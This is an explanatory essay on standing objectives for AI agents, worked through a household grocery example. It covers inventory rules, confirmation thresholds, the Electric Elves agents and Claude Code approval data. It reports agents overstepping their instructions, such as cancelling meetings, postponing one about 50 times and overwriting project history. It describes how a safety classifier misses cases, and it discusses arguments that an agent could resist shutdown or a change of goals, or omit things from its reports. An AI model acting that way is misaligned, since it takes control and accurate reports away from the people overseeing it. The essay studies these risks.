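# Standing objectives for AI agents: how they differ from one-off instructions, and how users keep control

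## What standing objectives are and why people want them

A standing objective is an outcome that a person asks an AI agent to keep pursuing, or to keep true, until the objective expires or someone withdraws it. A one-off instruction ends once the agent has carried out a stated action or reached a stated result. People have mostly given software agents one-off instructions, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug. Standing objectives have a long history in stock management and agent research, and they now matter in practice to ordinary users because some consumer assistants carry work forward over time. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes two such assistants, Muse and OpenAI's dots.

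Suppose two adults share a household and have given an assistant access to their grocery account. One of them tells it to order two litres of milk. The assistant picks a carton, pays, and has finished the task. The other tells it, "Keep us near 100 g of protein per person per day, never below two litres of milk, for under $120 a week." This second request doesn't specify a shop, a delivery day or any product except milk. It sets a maximum for spending, a minimum for milk, and a target band for protein, meaning a range that counts as good enough. The assistant can therefore fail by supplying too much protein as well as too little, and the word "near" leaves the width of the band unspecified. No delivery completes the request, because even if every condition holds this week, the assistant has to meet them again the next.

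Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents as systems that can perform complex and consequential goal-directed action across several domains with limited outside control. They compare seven earlier definitions. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires only that a thing perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues, which is closer to present use, says that agentic systems take actions that contribute to goals "over an extended period of time", without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. That could mean one long task or a goal with no end date, and none of the seven definitions distinguishes between them.

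### Goals that end and goals that do not

Researchers who program agents drew the distinction well before language models could act as agents. Much of their work uses the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, goals it would like to accomplish, and intentions, which are goals it has adopted together with plans. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) illustrates the two main types of goal with a Mars rover. Measuring a particular rock is an achievement goal, which the rover drops once it has the measurement. Keeping enough battery charge to return to base is a maintenance goal, which the rover keeps monitoring wherever it travels. A maintenance goal can also specify a range, such as the acceptable temperatures in the thermostat example from *What is an intelligent system?* (2020). Early research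 concentrated on achievement goals, as *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) observed, and maintenance goals drew attention later.

Harland and his co-authors use a formal version of a maintenance goal that has four parts: a context in which it applies, a condition to keep true, a success condition and a failure condition. The goal ends when either of the last two is met. In the milk example, the context might be that the couple are at home, and the condition to keep true might be that the fridge holds at least two litres. "Success" here means only that the goal has stopped mattering, for instance because the couple have switched to oat milk, and not that the agent has accomplished anything.

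The goal is usually in a state called Monitoring, which achievement goals lack. In reactive maintenance, the goal becomes active when the agent believes the milk has fallen below two litres, and the agent then adopts an achievement goal to buy milk. An agent that can look ahead may instead act proactively, buying extra on Thursday because guests are coming on Saturday. Once the level is safe, the goal returns to Monitoring. If the goal is moved to the Suspended state, the agent stops watching the milk and aborts any purchase already under way for that goal. Each task that a standing objective produces is therefore much like a one-off instruction, except that the agent has written it.

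In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how a 32-billion-parameter coding model works through a list of small programming tasks. They propose that the model keeps re-reading the task description in its prompt, compares it with the work so far, and does whatever remains, rather than carrying an intention forward as it writes. When the researchers changed what certain components read from the description partway through a task, the model switched to a different task. The prompts contained only two to four short tasks, which is very different from shopping for someone over several months. Still, if this account is right, a standing objective guides an agent built on a language model only while its wording remains somewhere the model can read it.

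### The reorder rule

The simplest standing objective needs no AI. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, analysed a rule with two numbers, a reorder point s and a maximum stock S. If y is the stock at the moment of checking, the quantity to order, q, is:

- q = 0 if y is greater than s
- q = S − y if y is equal to or less than s

Suppose the household sets s = 2 litres and S = 6 litres, drinks a litre a day and checks every evening. Starting from 6 litres, the stock falls to 5, 4 and 3, and nothing happens. On the fourth evening it reaches 2, the rule triggers an order for 4, and if the shop delivers at once the fridge is back at 6. When the couple go away for a fortnight the orders stop, which a weekly subscription would not manage. (The rule counts litres, so it takes no account of the milk going off in the meantime.)

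Delivery usually takes time, so the reorder point has to be higher than the floor. Arrow and his co-authors show that with a fixed delay, the order should be placed when the stock equals the amount people will use while they wait. If delivery takes two days, an order placed at 2 litres arrives as the fridge runs empty. A household that never wants to drop below 2 litres therefore has to set s = 4, with 2 litres for the floor and 2 for the wait. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about software agents in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*. An agent that cannot predict a breach must act on a more cautious condition than the one it has to maintain, so a robot that must not run flat might head for the charger at 20 per cent.

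A delay can also cause double ordering. Suppose s is still 2 and the household orders 4 litres on Monday evening. On Tuesday the fridge holds 1 litre, and a rule that counts only what is in the fridge calls for another 5. Once both deliveries have arrived, on Thursday, there are 8 litres, two more than the maximum. Zheng and Federgruen's *Finding Optimal (s, S) Policies* instead applies the rule to the "inventory position", which is stock on hand plus orders outstanding, minus any unmet demand. On Tuesday that is 1 + 4 = 5, which is above s, so no second order goes out. An agent likewise has to keep track of what it has already started.

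The sizes of s and S depend on costs. Arrow and his co-authors count the fixed cost of handling an order, K, the cost of keeping stock, and a penalty for running out. With steady use of x litres a day, no bulk discount and a cost h for keeping one litre for a day, the best order size is √(2Kx/h), a result they credit in essence to earlier writers. If the couple value the bother of an order at $1.60 and keeping a litre for a day costs them 20 cents, mostly in spoilage, the formula gives √(2 × 1.60 × 1 ÷ 0.20) = 4 litres, the gap between s and S in the example. If an agent does the ordering, the bother falls to 10 cents and the shop charges nothing for delivery, the best order becomes one litre every day. Delegation makes each purchase easier to arrange, so it tends to produce more purchases for someone to monitor.

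### Handing over the outcome

A household that sets s and S has already decided what to buy, how much and when, so the software only has to count. With the longer request, the agent makes those decisions.

The agent must interpret "never" before it can settle on a rule. When consumption varies, more stock makes a shortage rarer without ruling it out. In an illustration with roughly normal demand, Arrow and his co-authors calculate that a penalty for running out worth 10 times the marginal cost of a unit justifies a shortage probability of about 5 per cent. If the penalty is 100 times that cost, the justified probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. Taken literally, "never" would require an unlimited penalty and unlimited storage. The couple would accept some risk of running out, but they have not told the agent how much.

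The agent also has to choose products. Two people at 100 g a day need 1,400 g of protein a week. Seven litres of milk supply roughly 240 g of that, so the agent has to plan the milk and the protein together and find the rest in chicken, eggs, lentils, tofu or whey powder. In effect, it chooses the couple's diet. It also decides when to buy, such as whether to wait for a discount on Thursday when three litres of milk are left. And it must decide what to measure. It can see purchases but not meals, so unless someone tells it about restaurant lunches and leftovers, it keeps the protein delivered near 100 g per person a day, which may differ a good deal from the protein eaten.

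How long a goal lasts and how much freedom it leaves the agent are separate matters. The reorder rule may run for years but leaves no freedom, while "plan Saturday's dinner for under $60" leaves plenty but ends on Saturday. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) similarly propose measuring an agent's independent operation, meaning how far it proceeds without human oversight, separately from its persistence in pursuing a goal despite obstacles. McKinsey's classification of shopping agents, in *The automation curve in agentic commerce*, puts subscriptions at level 0, purchases within preset bounds at level 3, and standing goals such as never running out of baby supplies at level 4. Only the level 4 goals are both long-lived and loosely specified.

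### What people gain, and when a fixed rule is enough

The most obvious benefit of a standing objective is that the user makes fewer requests. Ordering milk every four days means about 90 orders a year, and each requires someone to notice that the milk is low. With a standing objective, the agent both keeps track of the milk and orders it. The agent can also build on what it has learned. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents whose behaviour depends on records from earlier sessions, lists the benefits of keeping such records: the agent avoids repeating work, adjusts to a particular user and adapts without retraining. After a month, for example, it doesn't need to ask again which member of the household dislikes tofu.

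An agent with a standing objective can also respond to events that the user never saw, such as the usual brand going out of stock, the price of eggs doubling, or a supplier recalling a batch of yoghurt. A person who places one-off orders finds out at the checkout, if at all. The agent can change the plan beforehand, but this takes harder judgement because proactive agents have to decide both whether to intervene and when, as *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

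Finally, the agent can make trade-offs across weeks. It might spend $118 this week, including a large bag of lentils at a good price, and $95 next week. That choice spans more than one order. Wu and her colleagues tested a similar kind of planning with a simulated rover on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The rover had to visit up to 15 random locations without exhausting a battery that held enough charge for 40 moves. One version recharged whenever the battery fell to a fixed level of 20. Another predicted whether it would need to recharge on the way to its next destination. Two more used a scheduler that searched possible orderings of all the errands, one with the fixed recharge level and one with a level tied to the distance home. Every version made all its visits, so the researchers compared battery use, averaged over 100 runs. The version with only the fixed level used the most. Prediction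 reduced battery use, and the scheduler reduced it further, partly by merging steps that different errands shared. The grocery equivalent is one delivery for the milk, eggs and lentils instead of three. The rover's world was tiny and its energy use was known exactly, so the result shows where the savings come from but not how large they would be for groceries.

Where needs are predictable, most of this is unnecessary. If each order carries a fixed cost plus a constant price per unit, and the other costs are convex (roughly, they rise ever more steeply as stock moves away from its best level), then no agent can do better than a reorder rule of the (s, S) form. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extends this result to an unlimited number of periods. Zheng and Federgruen's method finds good values for s and S with only about 2.4 times the computation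 needed to evaluate a single pair. Subscriptions are cruder still, but plenty of people are content with them. McKinsey reports that around 23 per cent of US Amazon shoppers had at least one active Subscribe & Save order in 2024.

A fixed rule is also predictable, an advantage that matters more for control. Anyone can read "at two litres, fill up to six" and work out what it will do next Tuesday, which nobody can do with "keep us near 100 g of protein". But when needs change, the rule goes wrong and a person must fix it. In a compromise that probably suits many households, the agent studies consumption and proposes new values of s and S, the couple approve them, and purchases follow the rule.

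### Why standing objectives are harder to constrain

If an agent resets after every task, its designer can reason about one task at a time. The agent is behaving well if nothing is wrong with the request and it has authority for each action. Ding and her colleagues argue that this reasoning fails once past records can authorize future actions. For the household, this problem has five sources.

A standing objective has no natural end. A one-off order for two litres of milk is over when the milk arrives, and the agent then has no reason to spend more money. A request to keep the milk topped up always leaves something to do, because the fridge could be fuller and more milk will be needed next week. Formal definitions supply an ending. The one that Wu and her colleagues use includes a time after which the agent should drop the goal, but people talking to an assistant seldom think to add one.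 An agent also cannot keep the milk topped up while it is switched off, and much theoretical work on stoppable agents starts from this fact.

The wording of a standing objective stays the same when the user's circumstances or wishes change. One of the couple might take a job abroad, develop a kidney condition that calls for less protein, or get tired of lentils. A person shopping by hand would adjust without thinking about it, but the agent still has the instruction it was given in January. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, argue that an agent in a changing environment needs to re-evaluate regularly whether its current goals are the right ones to pursue. But the information it needs to do that may never appear in a grocery account.

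Small actions can add up to a problem that a check on individual purchases would miss. Suppose the couple used to spend $95 a week, and the agent treats the limit as an allowance and spends $119. No basket breaks the limit, but the couple spends $1,248 more over a year. Their diet can change gradually in the same way. Each switch to a cheaper protein is sensible on its own, but by spring the couple could be getting most of their protein from whey powder.

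An agent can keep its permission to act after the user has stopped checking what it does. In January the couple read every order confirmation, but by June they leave the messages unopened while the agent can still charge their card. More generally, Ding and her colleagues point out that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user intended it to lapse. Asking for approval each time would keep the couple involved, but they would get so many requests that they may soon approve them without reading.

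Standing objectives can also conflict. On Sunday evening, the agent has spent $119 of the $120 budget, and the milk is down to its last two litres. Buying more would exceed the budget, but waiting would let the milk fall below the minimum. The agent needs a conflict rule, which settles what takes priority when it cannot satisfy everything. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith suggest that when a task conflicts with a standing condition, it seems rational to suspend or abandon the task rather than knowingly let the condition fail. Under that rule, the agent would cancel the ingredients for an elaborate birthday cake if they would take the week over budget. The rule doesn't resolve the conflict over milk, because the budget and the milk minimum are both standing conditions and the couple have never ranked them.

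## When an agent should ask first: the Electric Elves and Claude Code

With $119 spent and two litres of milk left, the household's agent could ask the couple which limit to relax. More routinely, it could ask whether they want a particular order. But every question takes some of the attention the couple hoped to save by handing over the shopping. The agent therefore needs a confirmation threshold, a level of uncertainty, cost or irreversibility at which it must ask before acting.

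In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived such thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, a classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or draft the appointment without asking. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't, and the program took the option with the highest expected value.

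### Calculating the threshold

Suppose the agent is considering an order that the couple want with probability p. On a scale invented for this example, an order they want is worth 10 points, one they don't want costs 40, and a question costs 2 because it interrupts somebody. Assume for now that whoever answers is perfectly attentive, approving every wanted order and refusing every unwanted one. The expected values are then:

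- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 10p − 2
- acting: 10p − 40(1 − p), which simplifies to 50p − 40

Asking beats doing nothing when 10p − 2 > 0, which means p > 0.2. Acting beats asking when 50p − 40 > 10p − 2, which means p > 0.95. Between those two values, the agent should ask. If nobody were available to answer, acting would beat doing nothing whenever p > 0.8, so the chance to ask makes the agent hold back orders with p between 0.8 and 0.95 that it would otherwise place.

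The thresholds depend on how much harm a mistake or a question does. If the couple couldn't return the goods and a mistake would lose them 400 points, acting would beat asking only above p = 0.995. If they were busy and a question took away 6 points instead of 2, the range in which asking is best would shrink to between 0.6 and 0.85. Horvitz similarly argues that the threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. He also recommends that an agent do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A grocery agent could likewise put the whey powder in the basket and leave somebody else to check out.

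All of this depends on p, which is the agent's own estimate. Suppose the agent believes p is 0.96 and so acts without asking, but the couple want only 90 in 100 of such orders. Acting is then worth 5 points an order, while asking would have been worth 7. The agent won't learn that its estimate is too high from orders that nobody complains about.

### When the user approves without reading

Horvitz's formula can account for a careless user, because asking about an unwanted action is worth less if the user might approve it anyway. Suppose the couple still approve every order they want but catch only a quarter of the ones they don't. The other three-quarters go through and lose 40 points each, so asking is worth 10p − 2 − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 32. Acting without asking is then better when p is above 0.8.

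| Probability that the couple want the order | Do nothing | Ask an attentive user | Ask a user who catches a quarter of wrong orders | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −12 | −15 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 8 |

The threshold has fallen only because asking has become worse; acting is as risky as before and has the same value. At p = 0.8, 100 unapproved orders would gain 800 points from 80 welcome deliveries and lose 800 from 20 unwelcome ones. At p = 0.9, the agent should now act, but the household gets 5 points an order, compared with 7 if the user were attentive and the agent asked. At p = 0.5, the agent should now do nothing, although asking an attentive user would have been worthwhile.

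A quarter is also the break-even point for these numbers. If the couple catch a smaller share of the wrong orders, asking is not the best option at any value of p.

An agent that acts only above the strict threshold of 0.95 can still make mistakes. In 100 orders at p = 0.96, it should expect to place four that the couple don't want, losing 160 points. Asking an attentive user about all 100 would lose 200, so acting comes out ahead by 40. But an agent that orders daily would place 100 orders in a little over three months, and the errors may not be independent. If the agent has misunderstood which milk a visiting niece can drink, all four could be the same mistake, repeated until someone notices. One of the four could also be much more expensive than average, which is a reason to have a spending cap that applies however confident the agent is.

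### The Electric Elves

People may also not answer. When a user didn't respond to LookOut, its animated character waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the user lost only a little help with typing. Unanswered questions caused more trouble with the Electric Elves, personal agents that managed a research group's meetings at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute in 2000.

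Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the Electric Elves, a system they built and used themselves. Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, which tracked its user's whereabouts, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. It contacted people through their workstations, mobile phones or Palm VII handhelds. These were standing jobs, and the agents ran day and night. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own.

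In the first version, each agent learned from its user when to ask. Whenever Friday faced a decision, it recorded about a dozen features of the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. A standard machine-learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to leave the choice to the user.

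Early tests went well. Later, though, when Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted without the user's reply.

Once this version was running around the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday chose the wrong action when the five minutes ran out, and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. After another time-out, Tambe's Friday relied on a few examples again and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

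When Friday postponed the meeting 50 times, it was applying its learned rule correctly. Each five-minute delay was reasonable on its own, and a person asked to approve one might well have agreed. Together, the delays harmed the other people at the meeting, much as a series of sensible substitutions could change the household's diet.

The household example helps explain why Friday's five-minute limit failed. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that one of the couple answers before the shop stops taking orders, and that whether they answer does not depend on whether they want the goods. At p = 0.9, asking and then ordering if nobody replies is worth 5.8 points, against 4.3 for asking and not ordering if nobody replies. At p = 0.7, not ordering is better, by 2.9 points to 1.4. An agent should treat silence as permission only when acting without asking would have been better than doing nothing.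 Friday's limit applied to every decision, including the kinds it made badly.

### Planning when to wait, ask, act or buy time

The researchers replaced the learned rule with planning. Before handing over a decision, Friday planned what it would do if no answer came. It might ask the user, wait five minutes and then decide for itself, or it might first postpone the meeting to gain time and then ask again. Scerri and his co-authors call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. Its value depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the user is likely to answer, how much the delay harms everyone else, and how much disruption it would cause to gain more time.

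On average, people took five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a Palm handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Under the mathematical model, the agent should take a decision back from the user once the expected harm from waiting any longer exceeds the benefit of the user's better judgement. If that harm builds up at a steady rate and the user's chance of replying stays the same, the comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A household agent could wait days to hear whether the couple like a new brand of yoghurt, but it could not wait as long for an answer about milk, because the harm from delay rises sharply as the fridge empties.

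The researchers used a Markov decision process to find the best plan, which assigns an action to every situation the agent might reach and allows for uncertainty about what happens next. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states. The penalty for postponing a meeting depended on factors such as the number of attendees, and the planner in effect ruled out a fourth postponement.

In some of the researchers' calculations, the user's location made a large difference. For a small meeting in which the user had an active part, with the user in the office, acting immediately scored 14.8, asking and waiting forever scored −277, and asking and then taking the decision back scored 41.9. With the user away from the department, waiting forever scored about −60 million. For a large meeting at which an absent user would only have listened, asking first scored 14.6, the same as acting immediately. Asking and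 then taking the decision back did well in these examples, but the researchers found no strategy that did reasonably well in every situation. The original five-minute limit, for instance, worked when Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's, but did very badly when the user's was ten times better.

When the researchers varied the cost of rescheduling, Friday planned to ask most often at intermediate costs, so higher stakes did not always lead to more questions. Friday could safely decide by itself when the cost was low, and could be confident that it should leave the meeting alone when the cost was very high. A household agent considering a $300 freezer for bulk purchases might likewise reasonably decide against it without raising the idea.

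Users sometimes wanted to control when Friday asked, so the researchers gave them a tool for setting limits. Some users barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to consult them in certain situations, such as when they were in their offices at meeting time and knew they would answer. The planner rejected any plan that could break a limit, including plans whose early steps were harmless but could lead to a forbidden one. These limits held even if Friday's estimates were wrong, and users did not have to express their preferences as probabilities.

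After the change, the agents never repeated any of the four mistakes. The remaining errors were typically things like consulting the user a few minutes too early. This was a small trial without a control group, and its users included the system's designers. The planner also treated every answer from a user as correct. Some users also adapted to their agents, and started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

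The researchers found that one task did not need the planner. An auction among the agents chose the speaker for research meetings, and Friday had to decide when to close the bidding or leave the choice to the group's leader. Because circumstances barely changed between meetings, three lines of code closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full planner. Buying milk probably doesn't need a planner either, but buying a whole week's food does.

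The household's agent can also put off a decision when it shops online. If nobody has answered a question about Saturday's dinner, the agent can reserve a delivery slot and change the basket later, or buy one litre of milk instead of four. Either option has a drawback, but a smaller one than placing the wrong large order.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Data on a much larger scale is now available for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file, though users could choose to approve everything automatically.

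Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that more experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let the agent run with full auto-approval, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

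Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but other factors could contribute. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the product's default settings steered new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Most interruptions were for reasons other than safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

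The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and asked for approval for an action in only 11 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

The Claude Code figures come overwhelmingly from software engineering, in sessions with a person present, not from objectives that run for months. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even in January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A programmer who is watching can stop the agent and test the code before releasing it. The couple will usually be asleep or at work when their agent places an order, and they have no quick way to test a month's diet.

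### How much approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without checking them when there are many. A high approval rate does not establish fatigue by itself, because a careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless.

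Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a special environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

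Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier let through, so using both reviews on every command would have blocked 943.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

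In earlier tests, this arrangement wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Standing objectives are especially prone to this mistake because they build up a long record of past approvals. The couple's approval of a $40 cheese for one party does not authorise the agent to buy one every week.

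Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and their choice may depend on the task, so the difference could be partly due to the tasks themselves.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

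The testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent at which asking stopped being worthwhile for the household. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a destructive command can do far more damage than an unwanted delivery. But an automatic check can help in a way that lowering the threshold cannot. If one caught 89 per cent of the household's mistakes, the expected loss from four wrong orders would fall from 160 points to about 18. A check probably couldn't catch that many, because a command that deletes a database is usually recognisable as dangerous, while an order for lentils contains no sign that the couple are tired of them.

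### Permissions that people expect to lapse

A user can give an agent standing permission to take a class of future actions without asking each time. Even a user who reads the permission request carefully may misunderstand how long the permission lasts. Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, studied this with 23 pairs of people who already knew each other. The pairs talked about dinner, weekend plans and a holiday while a simulated assistant, operated by a researcher, listened and displayed suggestions. The assistant asked for permission before sharing anything it had overheard with an app's online service.

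In one version, the assistant asked every time, and everyone agreed that it asked too often. In another, participants could choose "always allow", for example to let a weather app use any location they mentioned. Nearly half found this confusing. Some couldn't tell whether they were approving the app or letting any app use the words they had just said. Some assumed that the permission would expire, one of them at the end of the day, but it lasted indefinitely. Others understood that it was permanent but thought it shouldn't be. In a third version, the assistant appeared to learn participants' preferences and asked only once or twice for each app. A slight majority preferred this to setting rules.

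The researchers had included some apps that asked for irrelevant information, such as a bedtime-story app that asked to use part of an unrelated conversation, and participants refused most of these requests. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their sessions lasted only five or ten minutes and the requests were obviously odd.

These were permissions to share speech, not to spend money, and the study does not report how many people expected them to lapse. But the same misunderstanding would matter more in a shopping account. One of the couple might tap "always allow" for a supermarket during a busy week, meaning it only for that week, and the agent could still be using the permission a year later. The participants' greatest worry was that an assistant might take actions with financial consequences, such as buying things or booking tickets.

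### Asking per action, per plan, by exception or at a review

Approving each action gives the couple a chance to stop any mistake before it happens. This suits rare, expensive purchases and the first few weeks with a new agent. But over months of grocery orders, the requests become routine, and no single request shows that the weekly bill is gradually rising.

An agent that asks for approval of each plan asks fewer questions, and each one covers more. On Sunday the agent might send the couple a list of the week's food, with the total cost and the main changes from last week. Claude Code users seem to examine plans more closely than commands: they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Part of that gap must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. If one question carries a 2-point penalty and covers ten orders, the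 penalty is 0.2 points an order, and asking can be worthwhile even when the couple catch only slightly more than 2.5 per cent of the unwanted ones. This assumes that a longer message is no more trouble to read, but even if the penalty doubled, the break-even rate would be only 5 per cent. The agent also needs to know which departures from the plan require another question. Replacing one brand of eggs with another probably doesn't, but replacing chicken with whey powder should.

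An agent that asks by exception proceeds unless an action falls into a category that requires confirmation. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it did so in 91 per cent of relevant test cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 100 per cent of financial transactions. A grocery agent following that rule would need approval for nearly everything it does, because most of its actions are purchases. The household would need narrower exceptions, such as a new shop, a product they have never bought, or anything they can't return. Small repeated actions can fall outside any such list, as the 50 postponements did. An instruction to ask first also works only while the agent still has it, and one email agent lost its instruction to wait.

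A periodic review of what the agent has done comes too late to stop a particular order, so it suits mistakes that are minor or reversible. But it can reveal gradual changes that are invisible in any single order. There is little evidence on whether people would do such reviews. In the study by Malkin and her colleagues, participants could open a screen listing the decisions the assistant had made for them, but only a minority did, mostly out of curiosity. Many of the others said they had forgotten about it. The sessions were too short to give people much to review, and the researchers mention a weekly review of permissions as a possibility but did not test it.

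A weekly plan with a short list of exceptions is probably the best starting point for the household, with a review of spending, diet and the agent's permissions every month or two. The agent should not rely on the couple to remember the review. If the permissions expire unless somebody renews them, a forgotten review will stop the orders, and the couple will notice when the milk stops arriving.

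## Theoretical proposals for bounding an agent's goal and keeping it stoppable

An expiry date or an off switch protects the household only if the agent does nothing to get around it. Suppose the agent's score is the number of days in a year on which the fridge holds enough milk. If the couple switch the agent off after day 100 and nobody else buys milk, it loses the remaining 265 points. An agent that had to place only one order, and did so on day 1, would lose nothing. The year-long score therefore gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody asked it to value its own survival.

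Omohundro (2008) called tendencies like this "drives", meaning that they appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it could then no longer play. It also has a reason to resist having draughts added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. By the same logic, an agent scored on dairy milk has a reason to resist a switch to oat milk.

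The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he holds that agents will probably adopt any sub-goal that helps with many different final goals in many different environments. His first two examples are staying switched on and keeping one's goals unchanged.

For the milk agent, the argument needs several assumptions. The agent must choose its actions by their expected score and look far enough ahead to count the lost days. It must also understand that the couple might switch it off, and have a feasible way to make that less likely. Nothing else in the score can outweigh the gain from doing so, and the milk supply must get worse when the agent stops. If the couple would keep the fridge stocked on 90 per cent of the remaining days, and those days still counted, the loss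 would fall from 265 points to about 26. A grocery agent has few ways to protect itself, but it could place orders months ahead or omit from its reports anything that might make the couple reconsider using it.

Philosophers disagree about how far Bostrom's argument applies. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports it, finding that agents with random basic desires are biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It objects that a result about most possible goals is a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave, and that feasible technical fixes might remove the problem.

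### Genies, sovereigns and tasks

Bostrom distinguishes between genies and sovereigns. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom had superintelligent machines in mind, but the guide points out that an AI with an ordinary office job would also be a sovereign. So would the couple's agent, once they have asked it to keep them near 100 g of protein. Bostrom considers the difference between the two kinds small. A genie obeying the single command "Keep us in milk for a year" would behave like a sovereign until the year ended.

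Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of task-directed AI restricts the commands an agent receives. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an agent that carries out short-term goals its users have chosen and leaves long-term strategy to them. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, adds that each order must be achievable with limited effort and resources. The agent can then ask its user questions before and during each task, and it needs no more power than the task requires.

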